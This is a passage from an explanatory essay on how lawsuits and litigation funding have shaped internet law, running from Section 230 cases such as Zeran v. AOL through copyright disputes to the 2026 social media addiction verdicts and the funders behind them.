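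In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit cancelled the approval, but for a different reason. Each Illinois class member would have received ten shares of the settlement, members in three other states five, and everyone else one. Judge Hamilton (2026) wrote for the court in *In re Clearview AI* that nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get one share. He saw no inherent problem with paying victims in equity or leaving out an injunction. He noted that the ACLU had already won the most important restrictions. He also noted that the nationwide claim rested on unjust enrichment, a theory that the states had used against the tobacco companies but that he considered speculative here.

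His opinion leaves other start-ups free to settle privacy claims with a share of their future profits. Such a settlement is better for the victims than bankruptcy, but it gives them a reason to hope the company grows. Their lawyers have the same reason, since they would be paid only when the class was. The ACLU was not asking for damages, so it could ignore Clearview's finances, and it got much better protection two years after filing.

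### Peter Thiel and Gawker

In 2007 the website Gawker published an article saying that Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was gay. He decided to find other people with claims against the company and pay for their lawsuits. In 2012 Gawker posted part of a secretly recorded video of the wrestler Hulk Hogan (Terry Bollea) having sex with a friend's wife, and Hogan sued for invasion of privacy. Thiel spent about $10 million on the case, according to *Billionaire admits he secretly funded Gawker's downfall* (Tacopino, 2016).

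In March 2016 a Florida jury awarded Hogan $115 million in compensation and $25 million in punitive damages. Thiel's role became public only that May. By then, the ABA Journal reported, observers had noticed that Hogan's lawyers had dropped a claim that would have let Gawker's insurer help with its defence and pay damages. A lawyer on a contingency fee would normally want to keep such a claim, because an insurer can be relied on to pay. Dropping it made sense if the aim was to make Gawker itself bear the whole loss.

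Gawker filed for bankruptcy in June, sold its other websites and closed gawker.com. In November it settled with Hogan for $31 million and gave up its appeal. It might well have won that appeal, since two earlier rulings had found that the First Amendment protected the post (Fortune, 2016). The suit destroyed the publisher but produced no appellate precedent on the verdict. Editors elsewhere still learned that a rich enemy could pay for someone else's claim, and Gawker's bankruptcy could deter them from running a story much as an appellate ruling would.

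Thiel called his spending philanthropy and said he wanted deterrence more than revenge. Hogan's grievance was much more serious than that of a worker who clocks in by fingerprint, and he would have struggled to pay for four years of litigation against a media company. Insurance Journal's *Hulk Hogan Privacy Suit Enjoys Litigation Financing from Tech Billionaire Thiel* (2016) quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh, who saw no conflict with Thiel's libertarian views, since most libertarians accept limits on free speech and Thiel presumably thought the video violated Hogan's rights. It is hard to justify letting the NAACP's donors pay for test cases while forbidding Thiel to do so because his motives were worse.

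Secrecy can also be defended. The merits of a claim don't depend on who pays for it, and a jury that hears about a billionaire may decide the case on its opinion of him. Donors to unpopular causes can face retaliation, and Thiel was paying for a suit against a company that published gossip about people like him. A critic in Fortune argued, however, that anonymity and unlimited money would let the rich use the courts to drain any publication of its money. A defendant unaware of the funder may also misjudge the case. Gawker could reasonably have expected Hogan to settle when the costs rose, as most plaintiffs would.

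The strongest argument against secrecy is that it left the judge with no reason to check whether Hogan had freely agreed to drop the insured claim. Dropping it served Thiel's purpose but removed a source of money for Hogan, who eventually received less than a quarter of his verdict. He may have agreed freely, but the judge did not know that someone else was paying. Telling the judge privately would have allowed that check without revealing Thiel's role to Gawker or distracting the jury.

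## Early internet law: the cases that fixed platform immunity and online copyright

Gawker could be held liable for the Hogan video because its own staff had posted it. If a user had posted the same clip on Facebook, Hogan could probably have sued only the user, because Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, shields online services from most liability for content that others supply. Congress wrote Section 230 in response to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a lawsuit by a fraudulent brokerage, and courts based much of their interpretation of it on *Zeran v. America Online*, a Seattle man's lawsuit over a hoax about T-shirts.

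### The bookshop and the newspaper

Under American defamation law, a newspaper is responsible for a libel it prints, even one in a reader's letter. A bookshop is responsible only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. When people began posting messages online, nobody knew which rule would apply to the companies that carried them.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York applied the bookshop rule to an early online service. CompuServe carried an outside firm's gossip newsletter about journalism, and the creators of a rival newsletter sued over its remarks about them. CompuServe did not review the newsletter before publication, and the judge wrote that it had no more editorial control than "a public library, book store, or newsstand" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2023, *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230*). CompuServe had not known about the remarks, so it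 won without a trial.

Prodigy, a competitor, advertised itself as a family service. It screened out swear words with software and appointed people to enforce its guidelines on its message boards. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its financial board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president of criminal fraud, and they sued Prodigy. In May 1995 Justice Stuart Ain, a New York trial judge, ruled that Prodigy was a publisher. He agreed that message boards were generally like bookshops, but held that Prodigy's "conscious choice" to control content had exposed it to greater liability (opinion reprinted in Issues in Internet Law). According to MediaLawLetter (1995), he left for trial whether the accusations were false and whether Prodigy had been careless.

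On this reasoning, a service that deleted 99 of 100 libels could be liable for the one it missed, while a service that deleted none would not be liable until someone complained. Ain was less worried than most observers because he thought customers might pay extra for a cleaner service.

Prodigy apologised that autumn, and Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit before trial. Prodigy said that neither side had paid the other, according to The Ethical Spectacle, an online magazine. The brokerage also agreed not to oppose Prodigy's request that Ain withdraw his ruling, but Ain refused because he thought the new field needed a precedent. Stratton Oakmont closed in 1996, and its founders pleaded guilty to securities fraud and money laundering in 1999, according to Wikipedia's *Stratton Oakmont, Inc. v. Prodigy Services Co*. The anonymous user's claims about the firm were therefore probably close to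 the truth.

### What Congress wrote

Ain's ruling did not bind other courts, but within months two members of the House, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, proposed a bill to reverse it. Senator James Exon wanted to make it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Congress combined the two proposals in the Communications Decency Act, which President Clinton signed on 8 February 1996. The Cox–Wyden part became Section 230.

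Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It also protects a service from liability for removing objectionable material in good faith. Neither protection affects federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

Rozenshtein points out that Congress could have reversed Ain's ruling with a much narrower sentence that stopped courts from treating a service as a publisher because it moderated content. The sponsors have since said they wanted to go further, but the text did not make clear how much further. In particular, it left unclear whether a service that knew about a libel and left it up was still liable, as a bookshop would be.

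New York's courts might have corrected the problem without Congress. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), an impostor opened Prodigy accounts in a teenage boy's name and used them to send vulgar messages. The state's highest court held that Prodigy was not the publisher of those messages, and that removing swear words from some messages did not make it responsible for the millions it had no part in.

### *Zeran v. AOL*

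In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts printed with jokes about the attack. The advertisement told buyers to call "Ken" and gave Kenneth Zeran's number. Zeran ran a real estate magazine from his home in Seattle, according to NPR's *The story of Section 230 goes back to an AOL troll* (2021). He could not change the number because his customers used it. AOL deleted the advertisement, but more appeared from accounts opened with false details. Within five days Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Then an Oklahoma City radio presenter read the advertisement on air and urged listeners to call him, and the death threats multiplied.

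Nobody has ever identified the hoaxer. Zeran sued the radio station unsuccessfully, and in April 1996 he sued AOL, two months after Section 230 became law.

Zeran's lawyers argued that once he had complained about the first advertisement, AOL had a duty to delete it promptly, tell subscribers it was a hoax and screen new messages for his phone number. They did not claim that AOL should have caught it before he complained. They relied on *Cubby*, under which a distributor is liable for a libel it knows about. Section 230 mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors, so they argued that it left distributor liability in place.

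AOL changed its defence halfway through the case. Its first lawyers, in Oklahoma, got the suit moved to AOL's home district in Virginia and argued that the company owed Zeran no duty, without relying directly on Section 230. Patrick Carome, who later represented AOL, says in an interview with Dick and Johnson, *A Brief History of Section 230, With Patrick Carome*, that AOL then asked several law firms how they would defend the case and chose his firm's proposal. That proposal rested on Section 230, which no court had yet interpreted. Zeran's lawyers complained that AOL was contradicting its earlier brief. AOL replied that nothing prevented it from "refining its legal theory", according to the court papers filed with *Memorandum in Support of Defendant's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (Kline, Carome and colleagues, 1997).

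AOL's Section 230 defence fits what Galanter called playing for rules. A ruling that AOL owed Zeran no duty would have settled one dispute under one state's law, while a ruling on Section 230 could protect AOL from similar claims everywhere. The defence may also simply have been AOL's best chance of winning.

Zeran had three lawyers, in New York, Oklahoma City and Roanoke, while AOL had four from Carome's firm and two of its own. The briefs do not record how Zeran paid his lawyers. They understood the stakes and told the judge that a jury would be setting the standard of care for message boards for the first time. But Zeran had only this case, so he could not wait for one with better facts, as a firm with many such clients could have.

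Zeran lost before trial, and the Fourth Circuit unanimously upheld the decision in November 1997. In *Zeran v. America Online*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) reasoned that distributor liability is "merely a subset, or a species, of publisher liability". Defamation law punishes only publication, so a bookshop that knowingly sells a libel is liable as a kind of publisher. Likewise, a service that receives a complaint must decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw a message, which is a publisher's decision.

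Wilkinson also reasoned that if complaints created liability, a service would have to investigate each one and make a quick legal judgment. It could be liable for leaving a message up but not for taking it down, so it would usually delete the message. Anyone could then silence a critic simply by complaining. Services would also avoid checking their own boards, because checking would give them the knowledge that made them liable. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Zeran's appeal.

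### Would another plaintiff have produced another rule?

By 2017 every federal appeals court to consider *Zeran*'s rule had applied it, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Zeran v. AOL and Its Inconsistent Legacy* (2017). The law professor Eric Goldman told the Daily Journal that the decision "cleared the field" because it came before there were many contrary precedents (*The law that built the internet and continues to test the courts*, 2026). It also let services win early and cheaply, which gave contingency-fee lawyers a reason to refuse later cases. In 2002 a congressional committee endorsed the decision in a report on another internet bill.

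Techdirt's *The First Hard Case* (2020) argues that the outcome in *Zeran* was not an accident of who sued first, because Zeran was a very sympathetic plaintiff and the judges followed the statute anyway. Later cases support this view. In *Doe v. America Online* (2001), a mother sued because a man had used AOL chat rooms to market recordings of her son's sexual abuse, and the Florida Supreme Court still applied *Zeran*. The California Supreme Court did the same in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), although it found the implications disturbing.

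But the text was less clear than these results suggest. The Florida court split four to three, and a California appeals court rejected *Zeran* before the state's highest court reversed that decision. Carome recalls that the trial judge in *Zeran* was sceptical at the hearing. Rozenshtein notes that Ain had treated publishers and distributors as separate categories, so a Congress responding to his ruling may have used "publisher" in the same narrow sense. He also doubts that Congress wanted to minimise regulation, since the same Act made indecency punishable by prison. But he accepts Wilkinson's point that liability for known libels would discourage moderation.

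Zeran's claim also helped AOL, despite his suffering. AOL had been deleting the advertisements, so he had to argue that it also had a duty to screen future ones. That allowed AOL to respond that a single complaint would force it to review every later message on its system, indefinitely. AOL would have found it much harder to call the burden impossible if the first plaintiff had instead asked it to delete one message that it admitted was false but had left up for a year.

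Whoever sued first would probably have lost a claim over a libel that the service did not know about. The order of cases may well have decided the rest of the rule, that a service is immune even when it knows about the libel. Eleven months after *Zeran*, Congress adopted a notice rule for copyright. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a service that hosts infringing files only if it removes them promptly after a proper complaint. Online services have survived under this rule, though copyright owners have sent many mistaken or abusive complaints, much as Wilkinson predicted.

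### *Reno v. ACLU*, a planned test case

While AOL was relying on Section 230, it was also challenging Exon's indecency provisions in the same Act. The ACLU had sued over those provisions on the day Clinton signed the Act. AOL, the American Library Association and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised a second suit, which the court combined with the first. The second suit's plaintiffs included nearly 30 organisations and more than 50,000 internet users, according to the ACLU.

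The ACLU's lawyer Ann Beeson looked for plaintiffs whose websites were explicit enough to risk prosecution but valuable enough that judges would not want their owners jailed. Chris Hansen, who led the case, said the lawyers expected to lose if it seemed to be about *Penthouse*'s photographs (Yachot, 2017, *The ‘Magna Carta’ of Cyberspace Turns 20*). The 20 plaintiffs they chose included Planned Parenthood, Stop Prisoner Rape and a site that gave sex advice to disabled people.

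The ACLU also wanted to be a plaintiff itself, so that the case would carry its name. To have standing, it needed indecent material on its new website, which had none. It posted a Supreme Court opinion that reproduced George Carlin's monologue about seven dirty words, and invited visitors to guess the words before reading it.

The plaintiffs did not have to fund the case because their lawyers worked for the ACLU and allied groups. They sought no damages, so the government could not end the case by paying them. The ACLU sued in Philadelphia, where one of its plaintiffs, an AIDS information project, was based. The Act sent constitutional challenges to a panel of three trial judges and then directly to the Supreme Court, so the coalition could get a national precedent quickly. Its lawyers ran a phone line into the courtroom and showed the judges what a website looked like.

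In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions of the Communications Decency Act. Seven justices joined the main opinion, and the other two would have upheld only a small part of them. As the ACLU wanted, the Court gave online speech the same strong First Amendment protection as books, rather than the weaker protection given to broadcasting. AOL had helped to remove the provisions that threatened it, while Section 230, which protected it, remained in force.

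Careful planning may not have been essential to the result, since the editor of a small online newspaper also won an injunction in his own New York challenge, *Shea v. Reno*. But the Supreme Court relied heavily on the Philadelphia judges' detailed findings about how the internet worked, and a single editor would have struggled to assemble the evidence behind them.

### From Betamax to Grokster

Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, so record companies and film studios could still sue services over what users shared. They were repeat litigants who could pay for their own cases, and statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement made their threats serious. Their main obstacle was Sony v. Universal (1984), a case film studios had brought and lost, in which the Supreme Court held that selling video recorders was not contributory infringement because the machines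 had substantial non-infringing uses.

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax video recorder. They also named one Betamax owner, who had agreed to be sued, but sought nothing from him. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that recording a programme to watch later was fair use, which needs no permission from the copyright owner. It also held that Sony was not liable for selling a product "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", even if some customers infringed copyright. Some copyright owners did not object to home recording, including the children's television presenter Fred Rogers, who testified for Sony. The studios had chosen to sue a respectable manufacturer whose customers were ordinary families, and the resulting rule also protected makers of later copying technologies.

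The record companies' first major lawsuit against digital music also failed. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit refused to stop sales of the Rio, an early portable MP3 player. Six months later the companies sued Napster, this time with a much stronger case on the facts. Napster's users copied songs from one another's computers, using its central index to find them. The Ninth Circuit cited evidence that as many as 87% of the available files might be copyrighted. An internal Napster document had discussed the need to stay ignorant of users' identities because they were exchanging pirated music.

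In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), the court accepted that under *Sony* it could not presume Napster knew of infringement just because people could misuse its system. But Napster actually knew of specific infringing files and could have blocked access to them. Napster soon shut down. Music companies then sued one of Napster's venture capital investors and the media group Bertelsmann, which had lent Napster tens of millions of dollars. Anyone considering financing a similar company now had to weigh the risk of being sued.

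The next file-sharing companies designed their systems around the *Napster* ruling. Grokster and StreamCast supplied software but kept no central index, so they could claim not to know which files users were copying. They won in the trial court and the Ninth Circuit, both of which relied on *Sony*. The studios and record companies then persuaded the Supreme Court to focus on the companies' intentions rather than the software itself. The evidence showed that both companies had courted former Napster users, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising as use increased.

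In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held unanimously that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for its users' infringement. It did not need to decide whether *Sony* protected more neutral software, a question on which six justices split three to three in separate opinions. The entertainment companies thus won a new rule without overturning *Sony*, largely because the defendants' own documents were so damaging. Grokster agreed to pay $50 million and closed.

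The new rule was expensive for innocent companies as well, because it depended on intent. Intent is a question of fact, which lets a plaintiff demand internal emails, while a defendant can often win under Section 230 before discovery. *How the Supreme Court Ignored the Lesson of Zeran* argues that the Court damaged internet copyright law by failing to learn from the AOL case. The entertainment companies could reply that a rule like *Zeran*'s would have left them with claims only against millions of individual users. They did sue thousands of music fans, which was slow and very unpopular.

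### Terrorism suits and the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court first agreed to interpret Section 230 in 2022 because of a campaign of lawsuits by a few law firms. Starting in 2016, families of people killed in terrorist attacks sued Google, Twitter and Facebook, arguing that the companies had helped the Islamic State by carrying its videos and recommending them to users. Keith Altman, a Michigan lawyer, filed many of the suits, and the Israeli campaign group Shurat HaDin worked on others. The Anti-Terrorism Act triples a successful plaintiff's damages, and in 2016 Congress extended it to people who aid and abet certain attacks. The firms could reuse the same legal theory and much of the research after each attack.

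Families of terrorism victims who sued online platforms lost nearly every case. Some judges dismissed the claims under Section 230, and others found too weak a connection between the platform and the attack. The Ninth Circuit decided several of the suits together in 2021. It held that Section 230 barred most of the claims in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a suit over the murder of an American student in Paris. But it let *Taamneh v. Twitter*, a suit over a nightclub shooting in Istanbul, go ahead. The trial judge in *Taamneh* had not ruled on Section 230, so the appeal concerned only whether the family had a valid claim for aiding terrorism.

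The Gonzalez family asked the Supreme Court to decide whether Section 230 protects recommendations. Twitter then asked the Court to hear *Taamneh* as well if it took *Gonzalez*, which gave the justices a way to rule for the platforms without interpreting Section 230. At the *Gonzalez* hearing, three justices said they were confused, and Justice Kagan remarked that the Court's members were not "the nine greatest experts on the Internet", as Rozenshtein recounts.

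In May 2023 the Court ruled unanimously for Twitter. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The platforms had offered the same services to everyone, their algorithms had matched the Islamic State's videos to users as they did any other content, and the family had shown no special link between those services and the Istanbul attack. The Court then sent *Gonzalez* back to the lower court in a short unsigned opinion, because that claim seemed to fail for the same reason.

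The lawyers had sympathetic clients, but they could not show that YouTube's recommendations had led anyone to carry out the Paris attack. In 2020, Justice Thomas had invited a case on the scope of Section 230, and a plaintiff with better evidence of causation might have obtained a ruling. The terrorism suits instead gave platforms a second defence, which could help them even if Congress repealed Section 230.

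Lower courts have since disagreed about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that they can be the platform's own speech, which the statute does not protect. The following year, the Fourth Circuit held in *M.P. v. Meta* that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church. Goldman's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* called this a return towards *Zeran* after a 2022 ruling by the same court that had seemed to abandon it. Other plaintiffs have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over an app's design. The parents of young men killed in a car crash, for example, sued over Snapchat's speed filter.

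## Social media addiction trials and the investors behind them

Before the parents in the Snapchat crash case sued over the app's design, Matthew Herrick had made the same kind of claim against the dating app Grindr and lost.

### From *Herrick* to *Lemmon*

In late 2016 Herrick's former boyfriend began opening Grindr profiles in Herrick's name. The profiles directed men to Herrick and said that he wanted rough sex and would only pretend to resist. More than a thousand men came to his home and workplace. Herrick and others complained to Grindr about 100 times and received only automatic replies. Section 230 plainly protected Grindr from a claim over the profiles, so his lawyers sued over the software, arguing that it was a defective product because it lacked ordinary safeguards against impersonation and abuse.

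In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), the Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred this claim too. The safeguards mattered only because of what the former boyfriend had posted, so Herrick was still trying to hold Grindr liable for another person's content. The court did not publish its decision as a precedent, which left other lawyers free to try again with better facts.

In 2017, two 17-year-olds and a 20-year-old died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the phone's speed over a picture. Many users believed that Snapchat secretly rewarded anyone who reached 100. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that the parents could sue for negligent design because Snap had made the filter itself and their claim did not depend on anything a user had posted.

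The court published that decision, so it binds federal trial courts in California. But it does not save every design claim. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the same court rejected the design claims of a plaintiff who said that adults he met through the app had raped him when he was 15. The judges thought Grindr could have met the duty he alleged only by policing what its users told each other.

### Suing over the feed

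A social media feed is harder to classify than a speed filter, because the company designs the feed but other people make most of what appears in it. Matthew Bergman, a Seattle lawyer who had long worked on asbestos cases, founded the Social Media Victims Law Center to bring claims over such feeds. According to the firm's *Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, testimony by the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen prompted him to do so, and the firm has more than 1,200 clients. Two coordinated proceedings began in October 2022, according to the Daily Journal. Judge Carolyn Kuhl manages the California state cases (JCCP 5255) in Los Angeles, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers manages the federal ones in Oakland.

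The plaintiffs' argument starts with features the companies built. Infinite scroll removes natural stopping points, autoplay starts the next video before the viewer chooses it, and notifications bring back users who have left. Wietlispach quotes the engineer who designed infinite scroll comparing his job to sprinkling cocaine over an app. The plaintiffs say the companies knew these features encouraged compulsive use by children and gave no warning. They argue that if a child then became depressed, the company's own carelessness was a cause, whatever the child had been watching.

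The companies reply that nobody can separate the design from the content. They argue that an endless feed with nothing in it would addict no one, so the harm must come from what other people posted. But if two apps carried the same videos, the one that sent notifications at midnight might still do more harm. It is difficult to prove that the notifications harmed a particular child, because no one can observe how that child would have fared without them.

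The two judges limited the claims in different ways. In October 2023 Kuhl rejected the product liability claims because she did not think the platforms were legally products, but she let the negligence claims proceed. A month later Gonzalez Rogers considered the features one at a time. She held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds, recommendation algorithms and the failure to block the apps at night, but not those over weak parental controls, poor age checks or accounts that were hard to delete.

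### *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*

The plaintiff in Kuhl's first bellwether trial was a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Snap settled with her on 20 January 2026. TikTok settled a week later, hours before jury selection, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). Neither company disclosed what it paid.

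Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, went to trial. They argued that other things in K.G.M.'s life had caused her problems, and YouTube added that it was not a social media platform. On 25 March the jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*). Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and Google's was $1.8 million.

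Both companies could easily afford that. The verdict matters because individuals and families had brought more than 3,000 claims by July, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Nears Settlement of Addiction Case Ahead of Jury Trial* (2026). At $6 million each, 3,000 claims would cost $18 billion. The actual total would probably be lower, since many of the other plaintiffs will have weaker evidence or less serious injuries, but even a tenth of that, $1.8 billion, would be a large sum.

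In June Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". Both companies appealed in July. If the California Court of Appeal publishes its decision, every trial court in the state will have to follow it unless the state's supreme court intervenes.

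The companies have settled most of the later claims that came close to trial. Google, TikTok and Snap settled with a second plaintiff, R.K.C., which left Meta as the only defendant due to face a jury in late July. All four companies then settled with two teenagers whose trial was to start in November. Snap was the last to agree, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026). The next test trials should begin in March 2027. Snap has avoided any verdict on Snapchat's design by settling all three cases. Meta and Google are paying for an appeal whose result will also affect Snap.

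### New Mexico sues over deception and public nuisance

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of deceiving the public about how safe its platforms were for children and of creating a public nuisance. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state avoided Section 230 by suing over Meta's own conduct rather than its users' posts.

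The deception claim went to a jury first. In March 2026, a day before the K.G.M. verdict, the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The judge had told the jurors to count the under-18s in New Mexico who used the platforms because they did not know the risks. The state therefore did not have to prove that Instagram had made any particular child ill, which was the hardest part of K.G.M.'s case.

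Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury and ruled in August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an activity that harms the health, safety or shared resources of a whole community, and water pollution is a traditional example. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites a 2019 internal Meta document reporting that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. Biedscheid accepted that poverty, violence and other social media companies also harmed the state's children, but he held Meta liable because it had contributed substantially to the harm.

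The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. The state had wanted 15 years of spending, but he allowed five and reduced the amount to reflect Meta's market share. He found no binding authority on Section 230 close enough to guide him, so he relied on out-of-state rulings. These included *Lemmon*, a decision about a speed filter, which helped support his judgment about sexual predators and lost sleep.

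Biedscheid also described the limits of a single lawsuit. He thought reliable age checks were the key to protecting children, but a federal children's privacy law limited the data he could order Meta to collect. Meta was also the only company in the case. If he had made Instagram much harder to join, teenagers would probably have moved to its competitors, so he left stricter checks to legislators. His order does limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to PBS, but it applies only in New Mexico, and Meta has said it will appeal.

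The law firm Motley Rice represented the state alongside the state's own lawyers. The firm also represents plaintiffs in the federal cases, and its predecessor represented many of the states that sued the tobacco companies.

### A failed appeal and a $17 billion settlement

In the federal cases, Gonzalez Rogers had refused to certify one of her rulings for early appeal, so Meta appealed later rulings without asking her to certify them. It argued that Section 230 gives companies a right not to be sued, and that an appeal after trial would come too late to protect that right.

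The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) rejected this argument on 10 August. The court held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, which a company can raise again after it loses, and dismissed the appeal. The Social Media Victims Law Center overstated the ruling when it told potential clients that the companies could no longer use Section 230 to escape suits over addictive design. The judges did not decide whether the statute protects infinite scroll or any other feature, and they noted that Gonzalez Rogers was still sceptical of some of the failure-to-warn claims.

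The ruling nonetheless gives plaintiffs more bargaining power. Since *Zeran*, Section 230 has been valuable to companies largely because it ended cases before discovery. In the western states, a company that loses its motion to dismiss must now usually hand over its documents, and perhaps go through a trial, before an appeals court will hear its Section 230 defence.

Eight days later the state attorneys general began their own trial against Meta in Gonzalez Rogers's court, and the two sides settled on 26 August. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes payments of up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to the court's approval. That maximum is about 1.2% of the $1.4 trillion that Meta had said the states were seeking.

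The settlement would change the apps more than any judgment so far. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either. These users would not see like counts on posts. If competing platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit would drop to one hour and the block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. That condition partly addresses Biedscheid's worry about teenagers moving to other apps.

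As in the tobacco settlement, the states obtained terms they might not have won in court. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in the injury cases that Section 230 barred claims over the lack of a night-time block. But Meta agreed to the terms without any court deciding that the law required them, so the terms would not bind TikTok or Snap.

### Flashlight Capital

The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., has had a funding arrangement with Flashlight Capital since June 2024, according to public records described in Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Litigation Funder* (2026). Flashlight is a separate vehicle of TRGP Capital, a litigation funder in Connecticut. In early 2024 it was raising a $250 million fund, with a British private equity firm as the lead investor.

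Michael Rozen, TRGP's founder, described Flashlight's general terms in 2024. He said it would support plaintiffs who had trouble finding funding, accept riskier and less lucrative cases, and take a smaller percentage of any award. The Legal Funding Journal, a trade publication, lists Flashlight among several new funders that aim for social benefit as well as profit. How much Flashlight gave Bergman's firm, what share it will receive and whether it has any say over settlements are not public. Flashlight would not comment on the arrangement, and Bergman did not respond to Bloomberg Law.

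Because of the timing, Flashlight can take only limited credit or blame. By June 2024 the coordinated proceedings were more than a year and a half old, and both judges had let many of the claims proceed. The money may have helped the firm reach a trial, but the firm had taken the largest legal risk before the arrangement began.

Most other funders waited longer. Martin Shellist of Virage Capital Management, which had no stake in the cases, told Bloomberg Law that no earlier decisions showed whether such claims had merit. Section 230 might have ended all the cases. Shellist also expected the litigation to take five to eight years to settle fully. A funder that wants 20% a year would need about $2.50 back on each dollar after five years, or $4.30 after eight. If the chance of winning is one in four, a win would have to pay about $10 for each dollar advanced after five years, or $17 after eight.

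Law firms need much of this money to find clients. Steve Nober, who runs a marketing company for mass injury suits, began advertising for social media addiction cases in 2021, and his company also introduces lawyers to funders. The marketers who spoke to Bloomberg Law did not give prices, but a hypothetical example shows why a firm might borrow. If advertising and screening cost $3,000 for each client signed, 1,200 clients cost $3.6 million. The firm would earn $48 million if every claim eventually brought in $100,000 and it kept 40%, but nothing if an appeals court decided that Section 230 bars the claims.

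Lawyers ran some of the advertisements for potential plaintiffs on social media, which meant paying the industry those plaintiffs would sue. Meta has since removed advertisements for addiction litigation from its platforms, according to a report linked in Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026).

Funders became more interested as the uncertainty fell. Jacob Malherbe, whose agency also recruits clients, said the companies' internal documents had changed many people's minds and that interest spiked after Snap and TikTok settled with K.G.M. in January 2026. The settlements spared Snap and TikTok a jury trial, but they also showed that defendants would pay before a verdict, which may have attracted money to the remaining claims.

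Bergman's firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, now also sues AI companies over chatbots. Its *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) describes the firm's clients as parents of children harmed by "social media and AI platforms". The public record does not show whether Flashlight's funding covers the AI suits.

### The size of the market and who controls a case

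New commitments by American litigation funders fell from $3.2 billion in 2022 to $2.3 billion in 2024, according to the advisory firm Westfleet. But large investors are still entering the business, including a unit of JPMorgan. In August 2026, Aperture Investors cited demand from plaintiffs' firms when it announced that its litigation finance business had $600 million in assets and could invest up to $1 billion, according to a Bloomberg Law article circulated by the law firm Robbins Geller (2026).

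Some funders want a stake in the law firm rather than in its cases. Most states allow only lawyers to own law firms. John Freund, of the Legal Funding Journal, explains that the funder Burford Capital has proposed splitting a firm into two companies. Lawyers would own the company that practises law, and investors could buy into the one that supplies its staff and services. An investor in the service company might profit from every case without having a contract in any of them, so a rule that requires parties to disclose funding contracts might not cover the investment.

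Some contracts give funders considerable power over the cases they pay for, although funders usually say that they do not control them. Burford's dispute with the food distributor Sysco is an example. Burford had advanced about $140 million for Sysco's price-fixing claims against meat producers. When Sysco tried to settle some of the claims in 2022, Burford thought the price was too low and got arbitrators to block the deals. The companies ended the dispute by transferring the claims to a Burford affiliate. A teenager with one claim would be in a much weaker position than Sysco, a rich company with excellent lawyers, even with the legal right to decide whether to settle.

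Insurers are among the fiercest critics of litigation funding. Chubb, Liberty Mutual, Nationwide and others have lobbied against funders in Washington, and executives have threatened to refuse insurance to companies that invest in funders, as Freund reports. The insurers say funders push up the cost of claims. That may well be true, but insurers pay those claims, and their costs would also rise if a funder let an injured person hold out for a fair settlement. Funders say they give people without money access to the courts, but they earn nothing from a strong claim worth $50,000 and seldom offer to pay for one.

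The social media cases support each side on one point. Most investors stayed away until the claims looked stronger, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that they flood the courts with baseless suits. But because investors waited, the first plaintiffs, who took the greatest risk, got little help from them and relied on lawyers working for contingency fees.

### Disclosure laws and bills in Congress

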